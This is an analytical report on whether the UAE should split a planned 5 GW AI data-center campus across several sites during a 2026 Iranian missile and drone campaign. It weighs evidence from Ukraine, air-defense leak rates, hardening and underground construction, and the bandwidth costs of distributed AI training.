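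In Kjell Hausken and Gregory Levitin's general models of attacks on infrastructure, splitting a system is not always worth the cost. *Efficiency of Even Separation of Parallel Elements with Variable Contest Intensity* (Hausken and Levitin, 2008) models a defender who divides one budget between separating the parts of a system and protecting them. In *Separation in homogeneous systems with independent identical elements* (Levitin and Hausken, 2010), the best choice depends on both sides' budgets, the cost of separation, how much output users need, and how strongly the result of an attack depends on which side spends more.

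The case for a single site gets some support from Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*. They define a system's defensibility as the share of its value that a given defense effort saves:

D = (value left after an attack with the defense − value left without it) ÷ original value

In their simplest model, a defended asset is perfectly safe, an undefended one is destroyed if attacked, and the attacker can see which is which. If the attacker can strike one of ten equal sites, protecting some of them doesn't reduce the loss, because the attacker will pick an unprotected one. Only protecting all ten prevents it. Protecting a single campus prevents the entire loss, so its defensibility is 1.

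But without defense, the campus loses everything, while the ten sites lose a tenth. A concentrated system can be easy to defend and still be in more danger than a dispersed one. For systems that are hard to defend, Bier and Gutfraind suggest deterrence or a better emergency response instead.

### Ukraine's power grid

The best real-world evidence on dispersal under repeated attack comes from Ukraine, although it is about power plants. The International Energy Agency's *Energy System Resilience* found that more than half of the country's centralized generating capacity had been damaged or destroyed, compared with 7% of its distributed capacity. Small plants are harder to find, especially new ones that do not appear on Soviet-era maps, and crews can replace a broken solar panel or battery without shutting down the rest.

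The gap probably overstates how much dispersal would help the UAE. Russia had good reason to target large plants first, and might have tried harder to hit small ones if they had supplied most of Ukraine's electricity. The Emirati sites would also be much bigger. If the 4 GW that may leave Abu Dhabi were split evenly among ten sites, each would have 400 MW. No Ukrainian region had more than 145 MW of distributed generation in total in February 2026, according to a map in *Holding the Grid* (2026), a study by the Ukrainian energy research group DiXi Group. Sites of 400 MW would be closer in size to the power stations Russia has been bombing, and satellites could find them.

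Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid show what concentrated strikes can do. In earlier winters, Russia spread its strikes across the country and knocked no facility completely out of service, Mariia Tsaturian, an energy analyst, said in The New York Times' *How Russia’s Scorched-Earth Attacks Put Ukraine’s Power Grid Near Collapse* (2026). Last winter it hit the same facilities repeatedly, cutting transmission lines to isolate regions from one another and then attacking the plants inside each region. On 31 January nearly all of Kyiv lost power for a few hours. Tsaturian says the earlier campaigns failed to bring down the grid, but DiXi Group records a near-total blackout on 23 November 2022, after strikes aimed mainly at substations and other parts of the grid.

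DiXi Group found that in many attacks on Ukraine, the power shortage came from damage to shared substations and lines, even where power plants could still run. After a raid in February 2026, damage to high-voltage substations forced nuclear plants to reduce their output, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Energy's *Meeting of the Headquarters for the Elimination of the Consequences of Emergencies* (2026). Similarly, a data center that survives a raid could still have to reduce or stop its work if it loses its power line.

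Local backups kept Kyiv's heating system broadly working through power cuts. The system had 136 backup generators, 15 units that produce both heat and power, and 69 mobile boilers, but these could not replace the three central plants that provide 47% of the city's heating capacity once Russia hit those plants directly. The IEA reports that Kharkiv, which relied more on small heat sources, was better prepared than Kyiv. The comparison is only suggestive, because Russia had made Kyiv a main target that winter. DiXi Group recommends adding small plants while keeping the large ones.

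Dispersal has also been slow in Ukraine. In January 2026 demand reached 18 GW, against about 11 GW of available capacity. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's distributed generation program has failed* quotes Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, a former head of the national grid operator, as saying the country had built only about 700 MW of small gas plants. The official figure from Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026) is 1.4 GW, a fifth of the 7 GW gap. Kudrytskyi estimated that 3 GW would cost $2.1 billion to $2.3 billion, but he also blamed lost time, poor management, corruption risks and a lack of interest from investors. The UAE should be able to move faster because it has more money and isn't replacing a grid during a bombing campaign.

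### Ukraine's data

Moving government data abroad worked better for Ukraine. The Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022) reports that Ukrainian law required most government data to stay on servers inside the country until parliament changed it in February 2022, the month Russia invaded. Early in the war, Russian missiles damaged a government data center, but officials had already copied its contents to a cloud in another country, according to Data Center Dynamics. Amazon says PrivatBank, the country's largest private bank, moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes of data from 3,500 servers to the cloud in less than 45 days.

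In a report quoted in C4ISRNET's *How the cloud saved Ukraine’s data from Russian attacks*, Microsoft credited the move with limiting the effect of Russian attacks. Microsoft and Amazon both sell cloud services, so they stand to gain from this conclusion. But Jarnecki (2025), a researcher at RUSI, also found that cloud hosting had kept Ukraine's government registries and battlefield systems running through physical attacks and cyberattacks.

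This success supports keeping backups abroad more than it supports splitting the campus. Ukraine had copied its data, so losing the building at home did not matter much. Splitting 5 GW across the UAE creates no second copy, because each site holds a different part of the capacity. When one site stops, its part is lost until the site is repaired. Data is cheap to copy, but a spare gigawatt of AI computers costs about as much as the first.

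Ukraine also moved its data beyond the reach of most Russian attacks, because striking a server in Poland would mean attacking a NATO member. No site in the UAE would have that protection.

### What analysts concluded from the Gulf strikes

The 2026 studies of Gulf data centers draw mainly on the attacks on Amazon, and there were too few of those attacks for a comparison like the IEA's. *Cloud to ground*, published in an Australian defense think tank's *The Strategist*, concludes that the systems that kept running were the best distributed rather than the most fortified. This holds for customers who could switch to a region outside the Gulf, but less so for those who relied on Amazon's three UAE zones.

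Those zones were physically separate but shared software, so the problems spread even to the undamaged one. The Strategist is right to ask how independent each site's power, network and software are. Separate buildings with separate generators can still fail together if one program assigns work to all of them.

Herzinger (2026), in *Gathering Clouds*, also argues for dispersal, and discloses that he works for Microsoft, which would benefit from it. He points to a US military cloud tender that requires data centers to be at least 400 miles (640 kilometers) apart and on separate power grids. The UAE is about 500 kilometers across at its widest, so no two sites in the country could meet that standard. The tender shows how far apart a cautious customer may want its sites to be, though a commercial cloud in a much smaller country need not follow the same model.

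Atalan therefore proposes, in *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*, that Gulf states back up one another's computing and also hold capacity in countries such as India, Singapore and the United States. Holding capacity outside the Gulf is the stronger proposal. Iran disabled data centers in both the UAE and Bahrain within two days, so a neighbor is a poor backup in a war like the current one. The consultancy BCG calls it "correlated disruption" when several supporting systems fail together and repair crews cannot easily reach them.

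### One well-defended site or many

The argument for a single site is that it can have the best defenses in the country. Marks thinks a 5 GW campus should have the dedicated interceptors and anti-drone systems that Gulf states already place around their energy and water plants. Soliman, who favors several sites, concedes that a whole country is usually harder to defend than a few points. Each site the UAE adds brings it closer to having to defend the whole country.

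However, very large campuses put enormous economic and military value into "a handful of fixed sites", according to two American naval scholars writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A more valuable target may attract a larger attack. If an attacker sent 60 drones at the single campus instead of 20, the chance of at least one hit would rise from 64% to 95%, even with the better defenses.

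If the campus were split into a few large sites, each divided into buildings that can run alone, each site would be big enough to justify its own air defenses, and no single hit should stop more than one building. What Reuters reported is consistent with this design, but also with a network of large sites that each fail as a whole, which would be much less robust.

It would help most to know how much the buildings on the original campus would depend on shared supplies. Engineers could find out by switching off each shared supply in turn and seeing what keeps running. If every building can run alone, splitting the campus gains little against a raid of this kind, and even slightly weaker defenses would cancel the gain. If a single failure stops them all, ten independent sites would be safer even if their defenses let through several times as many drones.

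Planners also need to know how much weaker the defenses would be if the same interceptors had to protect ten sites. The Emirati armed forces can estimate this best, but they are unlikely to publish the answer. In a long war, repair time may be decisive, and the UAE could shorten it by keeping spare transformers and cooling units in the country, wherever it puts the computers.

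## Can air defenses, concrete and tunnels protect the sites?

According to Soliman, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles, of which 150 hit, and 5,208 drones, of which 253 hit, by 6 May 2026. The leak rate, the share of weapons that get past the defenses and hit something, was therefore about 7% for missiles and 5% for drones. Soliman bases his view that air defenses can protect the data centers on these rates.

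If 5% of drones get past air defenses, that leak rate is low for a country but high for a data center. At that rate, at least one drone would hit the site in 64% of 20-drone raids. To get that below 10%, the defenders would have to cut each drone's chance of getting through to about 0.5%.

### Where the figures come from

Soliman names no source for the count and does not say which countries it covers. Many of the missiles must have been fired outside the Gulf, including at Israel, because Long War Journal's *Iran's war against regional states* reports about 1,200 fired at the UAE, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Qatar combined. *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel 2026), a study for the Washington think tank JINSA, counted about 1,560 ballistic missiles and 3,770 drones fired at more than a dozen countries by late March. More than 90 of the missiles and 180 of the drones hit, for leak rates of about 6%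 and 5%. Soliman's numbers look like a later version of this count or a similar one.

The Emirati defense ministry's figures are more relevant to the campus, but they are detailed only for about the first ten days. Reuters' *Factbox-Number of Iranian missiles and drones fired at Gulf countries* (2026) lists them up to 9 March. Of 253 ballistic missiles, the defenses intercepted 233, 18 fell into the sea and 2 landed in the UAE. Of 1,440 drones, 81 came down on Emirati territory.

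Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) reports that after 10 March the ministry replaced "detected" with "engaged" in its statements and stopped saying how many weapons it had shot down. By 4 May its total had reached 549 ballistic missiles, 29 cruise missiles and 2,260 drones, according to Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تعاملت مع 12 صاروخاً باليستياً و3 صواريخ جوالة* (2026). The ministry reported engaging 19 weapons that day. The same attack led to a fire in Fujairah's oil zone, according to JINSA's *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (2026), so the ministry's total can't be read as the number of weapons stopped.

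Later totals are too vague to give a leak rate. In June the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a regional bloc, said its members had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones (Gulf Times, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*, 2026). In November he told the United Nations that Iran had fired more than 7,000 (Kossaify, *Iran fired over 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf nations*, 2026). Both statements could be true, but he was probably using "intercepted" and "fired" loosely. Neither total is final, because Gulf countries reported more interceptions on 18 November (Alashray, *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts*, 2026).

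The most recent detailed record is from Saudi Arabia, which stopped 252 of 278 Houthi attacks in five months. The figures come from an intelligence assessment described in *Saudi Arabia shoots down 90 per cent of Houthi missiles* (Harding, 2026).

### Why "did not hit" does not mean "intercepted"

Soliman counts every missile that did not hit as intercepted. But some missiles break up in flight or land in empty desert, and defenders may hold their fire when they calculate that a missile will miss. In the Emirati figures to 9 March, 99% of the ballistic missiles did not land in the country, but the defenses intercepted only 92%. Pavithran's *UAE Defence Ministry* reports that two missiles aimed at shipping fell into the sea in August. Counting those as intercepted would overstate how well the defenses worked.

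An interception does not always prevent damage, because debris still falls to the ground and a missile with a cluster warhead can scatter its bomblets even after an interceptor hits it.

Leak rates have also varied widely with the target and the period:

| Target and period | Got through | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole region, ballistic missiles, to 6 May (Soliman) | 150 of 2,201 | 7% |
| Whole region, drones, to 6 May (Soliman) | 253 of 5,208 | 5% |
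| UAE, ballistic missiles, to 9 March (Reuters) | 2 of 253 | 1% |
| UAE, drones, to 9 March (Reuters) | 81 of 1,440 | 6% |
| Saudi Arabia, Houthi attacks, five months (Harding) | 26 of 278 | 9% |
| Israel, ballistic missiles, first two weeks (Cicurel) | not given | 3% |
| Israel, ballistic missiles, 13–22 March (Cicurel) | not given | 27% |
| Ships in the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz (Cicurel) | 14 of 26 | 54% |

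These figures are defined differently. The Emirati drone figure includes any drone that fell in the country, the Saudi figure includes attacks that may have missed, and the first Israeli figure includes only hits on populated areas. Even so, Israel's experience is a warning, because it has the best air defenses in the region and its leak rate still rose sharply within weeks. The rate rose because Iran used more cluster warheads and Israel let some of the bomblets fall to save interceptors.

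The official figures may also be too favorable. Park, in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, noted that the United States had not independently verified the high interception rates Gulf states reported, though these were similar to Ukraine's when it had enough interceptors. Iran's aim did not get worse as it fired less. Armstrong (2026), in *Michael Armstrong discusses how missile use has shaped the current war*, said that deaths per projectile in Arab countries barely changed from week to week and that missiles kept hitting precise targets.

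A reasonable assumption for the campus is that each drone has a 5% or 6% chance of getting past air defenses while the UAE has enough ammunition. If ammunition runs short, that chance could be several times higher.

### Layers of defense

Ballistic missiles can reach the UAE within three to ten minutes of launch. The American THAAD system intercepts them at high altitude, and Patriot interceptors engage those that come lower. The UAE also has the South Korean M-SAM II system. A photograph in Binnie's article shows launchers for all three at Al Dhafra Air Base in May 2025. The first gigawatt of the campus may therefore already be protected by some of the country's best missile defenses, although the base is also a target.

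Drones are slower than ballistic missiles but harder to find. They fly low, where radars designed to watch higher altitudes can miss them, and a crew can launch one from a pickup truck and drive away. Cicurel counted twice as many hits by drones as by ballistic missiles. Fighter aircraft and helicopters shoot some down far from the target, and short-range missiles and guns engage those that get closer. According to a Financial Times report cited by JINSA, Israel also sent the UAE a version of its Iron Beam laser during the war. A laser uses no interceptors, but it can engage only one target at a time and works poorly in dust or haze.

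Jamming blocks the satellite navigation or radio signals that guide a drone. It costs little per attack and may send the drone off course, though not necessarily away from the campus. It doesn't work against the fiber-optic drones that Iran has begun to use, because their operators steer them through a cable. A drone can also fly the last stretch on its own motion sensors, accurately enough to hit a target as large as a data center.

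Air defenses depend on radar, and Iran has attacked the radars too. It hit an early-warning radar in Qatar worth about $1.1 billion and a missile defense radar base in the UAE. A data center with its own interceptors would still have less time to use them if the national warning network were damaged.

According to Soliman, the UAE could either put dedicated defense systems around each cluster of data centers or rely on the national defenses that protect cities and military bases. He thinks the second option could be more expensive and riskier.

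A THAAD battery covers a wide area, so it makes little sense to buy one for each data center, while a gun with a range of a few kilometers protects only what is near it. It therefore makes sense to organize defense against ballistic missiles nationally and defense against drones locally. Under the new plan, each added site would need its own guns, short-range missiles and crews.

### What it costs to shoot down a drone

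A Shahed drone costs about $50,000 to $70,000, according to Cicurel. The newest Patriot interceptor costs the US Army about $4 million, roughly 60 to 80 times as much. People often cite such ratios to argue that the defender must eventually go bankrupt.

But Gulf and American forces generally do not fire Patriots at drones, as Park explains. They use aircraft, short-range defenses and purpose-built weapons such as laser-guided rockets, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Ballistic missiles are closer in price to the interceptors used against them. JINSA's *Cost Estimates During the U.S. Israel Iran War* (2025) estimates that the 574 missiles Iran fired at Israel in June 2025 cost $1.1 billion to $6.6 billion, or about $2 million to $11 million each. The shorter-range missiles that can reach the Gulf are probably cheaper, and defenders often fire more than one interceptor at each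 missile.

The defender also has to compare the price of an interceptor with the damage it prevents. One strike on the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain did about $200 million in damage, according to a Pentagon estimate that Cicurel cites. If a hit on a data center did that much damage, a $4 million interceptor would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a hit by two percentage points. A 100 MW building full of AI computers costs about $3.8 billion, so preventing a fire that would destroy it would justify spending far more on interceptors.

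The supply of interceptors limits the UAE's defenses more than their price does. The missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann, cited by Hvylya, estimated that defenders fired about 410 interceptors at the 165 ballistic missiles that targeted the UAE in the first two days, or 2.5 for each. He thought the UAE might have used 20% to 40% of its stock by then. Cicurel estimates that the UAE may have used about three-quarters of its Patriot interceptors by late March, but this depends on uncertain figures for prewar stocks and for how many of the interceptors American forces fired.

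Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026) reported that Gulf countries had together used at least 2,400 interceptors by 30 March, close to their known prewar stocks. The defense analyst Kelly Grieco said most of these countries "would have nothing left" without active American support.

Factories cannot replace interceptors quickly. At Hoffmann's ratio, the 549 ballistic missiles that the UAE had counted by 4 May would have required about 1,370 interceptors. Lockheed Martin was making 620 of the newest Patriot interceptors a year for all its customers. It has agreed to raise output to 2,000 a year, but will not reach that rate until the early 2030s.

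Iran has more missiles left than Washington suggested. American intelligence found in May that Iran still had about 70% of its prewar stock, according to Small Wars Journal's *Intel Suggests Iran’s Missiles Aren’t Gone* (2026).

The outlook is better for drone defense because guns and guided rockets are cheaper and easier to make than missile interceptors. In March the United States approved the sale of $2.1 billion of counter-drone systems to the UAE, though delivery dates were unclear. The UAE can buy good protection against drones within a few years, but it will have to share a limited supply of ballistic missile interceptors with its neighbors, Israel, and the American military, however much it is willing to pay.

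### Walls, concrete and spare equipment

Hardening limits the damage from weapons that get past air defenses. A Shahed drone weighs about 200 kilograms and usually carries a warhead of about 50 kilograms. Reinforced concrete can stop fragments and much of the blast from a near miss, and a thick enough roof may survive a direct hit. The small bomblets in cluster warheads cannot penetrate hardened shelters, according to Cicurel. But a ballistic missile can carry several hundred kilograms of explosive and arrive at several times the speed of sound, and no ordinary data center roof would stop it.

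Concrete is least useful for equipment that has to stay in the open. Walls can shield a transformer or a cooling unit from the side, but a cooling unit needs a free flow of air, so it cannot sit in a sealed concrete box. Steel mesh may set off a drone's warhead before it reaches the machine. The owner also needs spares. A building that needs ten cooling units and has twelve can lose two, unless the same explosion also destroys the pipes that connect the others.

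The power cut and water damage at Amazon's first site suggest that some of the best measures are inside the building. Fire walls between halls, separate electrical rooms and a way to switch off one hall at a time would have limited both. Soliman adds cheaper outdoor measures, such as building earth banks and clearing nearby terrain that could hide an approaching weapon.

The only published cost estimate comes from Integrated Security Systems (ISS), which told The Washington Post that features such as perimeter walls and protection for servers could add about 5% to 7% to costs. ISS sells ballistic and blast-proof panels, so it has an interest in making protection look affordable.

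For the $30 billion first phase, 5% to 7% is $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, assuming ISS means the full price, including the computers. If it means only land, buildings and utility works, which are about a third of the total in Epoch AI's model, the figure is roughly $500 million to $700 million. Neither figure is likely to include air defenses or digging, and ISS does not list spare power and cooling among the features.

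Even the higher figure is easy to justify. The first gigawatt will have ten 100 MW buildings, each worth about $3 billion at the Emirati price. Hardening all ten would pay for itself if it prevented losses equal to 50% to 70% of one building's value over the life of the project. It should also reduce the insurance bill, but no insurer has published a discount for hardened data centers. Hardening costs least in buildings not yet started. Khazna has already finished two, and adding thicker roofs to those would be harder.

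### Building underground

A few tens of meters of solid rock would protect computers from any drone and from the conventional warheads on Iran's missiles. The rock would also hide the layout of the halls from satellites. The tunnel entrances, power lines, data cables and cooling plant that connect the computers with the outside would remain exposed.

Heat is the main difficulty with tunnels, because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. In one day, a 100 MW data center gives off enough to warm a cube of rock 100 meters on each side by about 4 degrees Celsius. Rock conducts heat slowly, so the tunnel walls would get hot much sooner than the rock around them. Pumps have to carry the heat out to the air, a river or the sea, so an attacker who destroys the coolers on the surface can shut down the computers without damaging them.

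Underground construction would still protect the chips, which are most of the investment, so the owner would fare much better than if the building burned. It would protect the service less well, because damaged cooling units would take weeks or months to replace even with spares in the country.

Iran keeps many of its own missiles in tunnels, which may help explain why so much of the stock survived months of American and Israeli bombing. But the launchers have to come outside to fire, and the bombing was effective against them there. Iran fired more than 430 ballistic missiles on the first day but fewer than 30 a day in the second week, according to Cicurel.

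Several companies already run data centers underground, all far smaller than the campus:

- Pionen, in a former civil defense bunker under Stockholm, has backup generators of about 1.5 MW.
- Iron Mountain's data center in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania is in the range of 10 to 20 MW and uses water from an underground lake for cooling.
- Tencent, the Chinese internet company, dug tunnels into a hill in Guizhou province with room for about 300,000 servers. At an assumed 300 watts each, that is roughly 90 MW.
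- Lefdal, in a former mineral mine on the Norwegian coast, has room for about 200 MW and takes its cooling from a cold fjord.

The 4 GW that may leave the Abu Dhabi site would fill twenty mines the size of Lefdal. The Emirati mountains also have no cold fjord for cooling, and an oil zone in Fujairah, one of the two mountainous emirates, burned in the May attack. A mountain site of 20 to 100 MW for the government's most sensitive data would be within existing experience, but putting the whole network in mountains would go beyond it.

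A rough calculation suggests that time would be a bigger obstacle to digging than money. Lefdal has about 120,000 square meters of floor for its 200 MW, or 60,000 per 100 MW. If the halls were 10 meters high, builders would remove 600,000 cubic meters of rock for each 100 MW. At an assumed $200 to $500 per cubic meter, this would cost $120 million to $300 million, or 3% to 8% of the price of the data center. Newer racks take up less room, which would reduce the cost, while lining, ventilation and escape tunnels would add to it.

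If crews worked at five rock faces and cleared 400 cubic meters a day at each, the excavation would take about 300 days. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs about $550 million for a 100 MW data center, well above the cost of the digging. Builders could save some of that time by ordering equipment and building the substation while they dig. A shallow trench roofed with concrete and covered with earth would be quicker to build and would probably protect against drones, but not against a direct hit by a large missile.

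### What would show that the protection is enough

A low national leak rate would not show how well a particular site is protected. For that, the UAE would need to know how many drones reached the airspace around the site and how many of those hit it. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% get through, the defenders would have to stop about 600 drones in a row at sites with the same protection. The whole country had counted 2,260 drones by early May.

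There is no public count of how many weapons Iran aimed at the campus, so its lack of recorded hits is not evidence that air defenses protected it.

Since nobody can prove a leak rate that low in advance, the buildings have to be able to withstand a hit, which is easier to test. Engineers can set off a drone-sized warhead against a full-scale section of wall or roof. They can also run a finished hall at full load, disconnect the grid and a row of cooling units, and see whether it keeps working. For an underground site, the same test would show how much surface equipment it can lose before the computers shut down.

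The UAE's supply of interceptors matters as much as any test. If it had enough to repeat the first month of the war, and deliveries scheduled to refill its stocks within a year, a 5% leak rate would be a fair basis for planning. Governments keep these numbers secret, but insurers and large tenants could ask to see them in confidence. The best public sign that insurers had seen the numbers and found them convincing would be a large fall in the price of war insurance for hardened sites while the war was still going on.

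## What does a split cost in computing performance?

Running finished models at several sites barely reduces performance. Training one model across several sites at once can reduce it more, because the chips must keep exchanging data. The loss depends mainly on how much data the links between the sites can carry.

### Why training chips exchange data

An AI model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure its errors and calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce those errors.

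Engineers divide each batch of training data among many groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that the groups exchange gradients once per step and all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. No group can start the next step until the exchange finishes. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow part therefore leaves the other GPUs idle.

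Inference needs no such exchange between sites. The parameters no longer change, so each site can keep a copy of the model and answer requests on its own. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and one rack of the type planned for the campus has about 20 terabytes of fast memory. *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Google has routed requests between American and European computers with less than 1% overhead.

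### Delay and volume

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A 250-kilometer cable, long enough to connect the Abu Dhabi campus with the mountains of Fujairah, adds about 1.25 milliseconds each way, or 2.5 for a round trip.

A training step takes far longer than a round trip between the sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates about 5 seconds per step for a hypothetical 100-day training run on 10 GW of computers. One round trip per step would lengthen that run by 0.05%.

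The delay matters only if chips have to wait for it many times per step. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so chips within a group also divide the model itself. In a model with 100 layers, chips that share the work of each layer might exchange results four times per layer. If those chips were 250 kilometers apart, the 400 round trips would take one second for every small portion of the batch. Engineers therefore keep these exchanges inside one site and send only gradients over long distances.

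The volume of data is a bigger problem than latency. The gradient has one number for every parameter, so at two bytes per number, a full exchange for a trillion-parameter model sends 16 terabits in each direction. A link of 10 terabits per second takes 1.6 seconds to carry that, 640 times as long as light takes to make the round trip.

If the chips wait for the whole exchange, a 5-second step takes 6.6 seconds and a 100-day run takes 132 days. But chips can send the first parts of the gradient while they calculate the rest. Calculating the gradient takes about two-thirds of the computing time in a step, or 3.3 seconds, so in the best case the exchange finishes within that time and adds almost no time to the step.

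Longer training steps also reduce the share of time lost to waiting. The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 needed about 235,000 steps, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Spread over 100 days, that is one step every 37 seconds, so a wait of 1.6 seconds per step would add only 4% to the training time.

| Link capacity | Time to send 16 terabits | Added to a 5-second step if the chips wait |
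|---|---|---|
| 5 gigabits per second | 53 minutes | Impractical |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 32% |
| 136 terabits per second | 0.12 seconds | 2.4% |
| 400 terabits per second | 0.04 seconds | 0.8% |
| 6,000 terabits per second | 0.003 seconds | 0.05% |

### Faster links between sites

One remedy is to build links so fast that the exchange takes only a small part of each step. Companies lay fiber only for training traffic and send many wavelengths of light through each strand. Each site first combines the gradients from its own chips, so it sends out only one combined gradient. The sites then pass their gradients around a ring, adding them up along the way. The traffic between neighboring sites stays at about the size of the model, however many sites there are.

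Epoch AI's hypothetical network joins 23 American sites with 4,800 kilometers of fiber and links of 6,000 terabits per second. It could synchronize a model of 72 trillion parameters in about 220 milliseconds, which would add at most five days to a 100-day training run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

A network inside the UAE would be much cheaper. At Epoch AI's prices, a 1,000-kilometer ring joining five sites would cost about $60 million for the fiber and $24 million for the switches. That is less than 0.05% of the roughly $190 billion that 5 GW of data centers would cost, and it would still be under 0.5% if the network cost ten times as much.

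Several companies already train models this way:

- Nvidia tested the method in 2025 by training a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, according to Epoch AI.
- Microsoft has connected its AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fiber so that they can work on one training job. Its long-distance network supports up to 400 terabits per second, according to a company executive quoted by Lockwood, in *multicluster training*. That may be the capacity of the whole network rather than of one link.
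- OpenAI used more than one cluster of computers to train GPT-4.5, Lockwood also notes.
- Meta's Prometheus system joins buildings through a network that spans more than 100 kilometers, according to Lorica.
- Google Cloud says it can connect 134,000 of its own AI chips in one data center and more than a million across several sites.

WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a link of 136 terabits per second over 83 kilometers, with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. Light takes 0.83 milliseconds to make that round trip through fiber, so the equipment adds very little delay.

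Most of these figures come from companies that sell the technology, and Microsoft doesn't say how long its chips wait. But the companies are spending their own money on such networks, which is good evidence that the method works. The UAE is about 500 kilometers across, half the distance in Nvidia's test.

Microsoft used distant sites because no single place had enough land and power. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get one, partly because a future training method might need more communication than long-distance links can handle.

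### Synchronizing less often

The other remedy is to exchange data less often, so that ordinary links are enough. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and gets its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, up to 500 in the original experiments.
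3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old shared ones, which shows how far it has moved.
4. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site replaces its own copy with the new shared model and starts again.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and one site lowers it to 0.90 and the other to 0.94. The average reduction is 0.08, so simple averaging gives a new shared value of 0.92. DiLoCo also carries over part of the previous updates, which its inventors found works much better than simple averaging.

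If the sites in the trillion-parameter example ran 500 steps of 5 seconds each between exchanges, they would exchange their 16 terabits once every 42 minutes. A link of 100 gigabits per second could carry that in 160 seconds, adding about 6% to the training time.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, also avoids the sudden burst of traffic by splitting the model into pieces and sending them at different times while the chips keep working. With 24 pieces and one sent per step, the sites in the example would need a steady rate of about 130 gigabits per second, or less if they rounded the numbers to fewer bits.

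In both versions, the sites still have to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. A central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, waits briefly for others, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. A failed group gets no weight and catches up when it returns.

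A test of the method used a 5-billion-parameter model and simulated failures matching those of 1.2 million chips that each break down about once a year. With eight groups, the system spent 88% of its capacity on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop failed chips and carry on. The models trained on the two systems had almost the same average scores on text tests, at 69.8 and 69.7.

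Google DeepMind has also tried the method over long distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The training run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth instead of 198.

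### Does the model get worse?

Synchronizing less often changes the training itself, because each site spends part of the time improving a slightly different model. The evidence is mixed on how much this harms the final model.

Epoch AI's 2025 review found that training with DiLoCo across eight sites instead of one was equivalent to cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the loss grows steadily with each doubling of the number of sites, using five sites would be equivalent to a cut by a factor of about 1.4. A 5 GW network would then train a model about as well as a 3.6 GW campus. Building the missing 1.4 GW would cost more than $50 billion, hundreds of times the price of fast fiber.

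Newer results are better. Douillard, Rush and colleagues matched conventional training using eight groups on models of up to 9 billion parameters. The company Core Automation trained a model of about 32 billion parameters at sites in the United States and Asia, 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometers) apart, and reported slightly better results than its baseline, according to Lorica.

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reported worse results from training across three supercomputers. Communication took only 6% of the time, but the model reached a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for one trained at a single site. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. One likely cause is that the supercomputers synchronized only every 1,000 steps, while Google DeepMind's system refreshed each piece of the model every 24. The model was also small, and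 the gap may shrink as models grow.

The largest of these models is about a thirtieth the size of a trillion-parameter model, so network planners in the UAE can't count on the loss being zero at that scale. Fast fiber is the safer choice for regular use in a country this small. Infrequent synchronization is more useful as a fallback that could keep a training run going when a link fails.

### What the campus is for

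G42 and the two governments do not appear to have published how the campus would be divided between training and inference. Public statements point mostly to inference, which means running models for users. The U.S. Department of Commerce described low-delay services, Ellison promised to connect Emirati agencies and companies to advanced models, and Xiao hoped to export AI services.

The Emirati government will itself be a large customer. In April 2026 it set a goal of using AI agents in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years, EconoTimes reported. Because agents work through tasks in many steps, they can use far more computing than a chatbot, but all of that computing is inference.

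Some training is still likely. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user of the first gigawatt, and OpenAI both trains and runs models. The same Nvidia racks can do either job, so a tenant can switch between them.

A growing part of training is also easy to split. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training chips adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which can use a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. According to Epoch AI, one such project, INTELLECT-2, involved more than 800 separate machines or groups of machines and used four times as much computing for inference as for training.

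The main link between the training GPUs and the inference GPUs carries new copies of the model, and better software can shorten the wait for them. *TensorHub* (2026) put 16 training GPUs in one data center and 8 inference GPUs in another, and cut the time per step from 68 seconds to 60 by copying the model more efficiently.

A single training run was unlikely to use all 5 GW even under the original plan, because the American cloud companies that were to share most of the campus are competitors, and each would have trained its own models on its own share. If each company gets a whole site in the new network, it loses little computing performance from the split.

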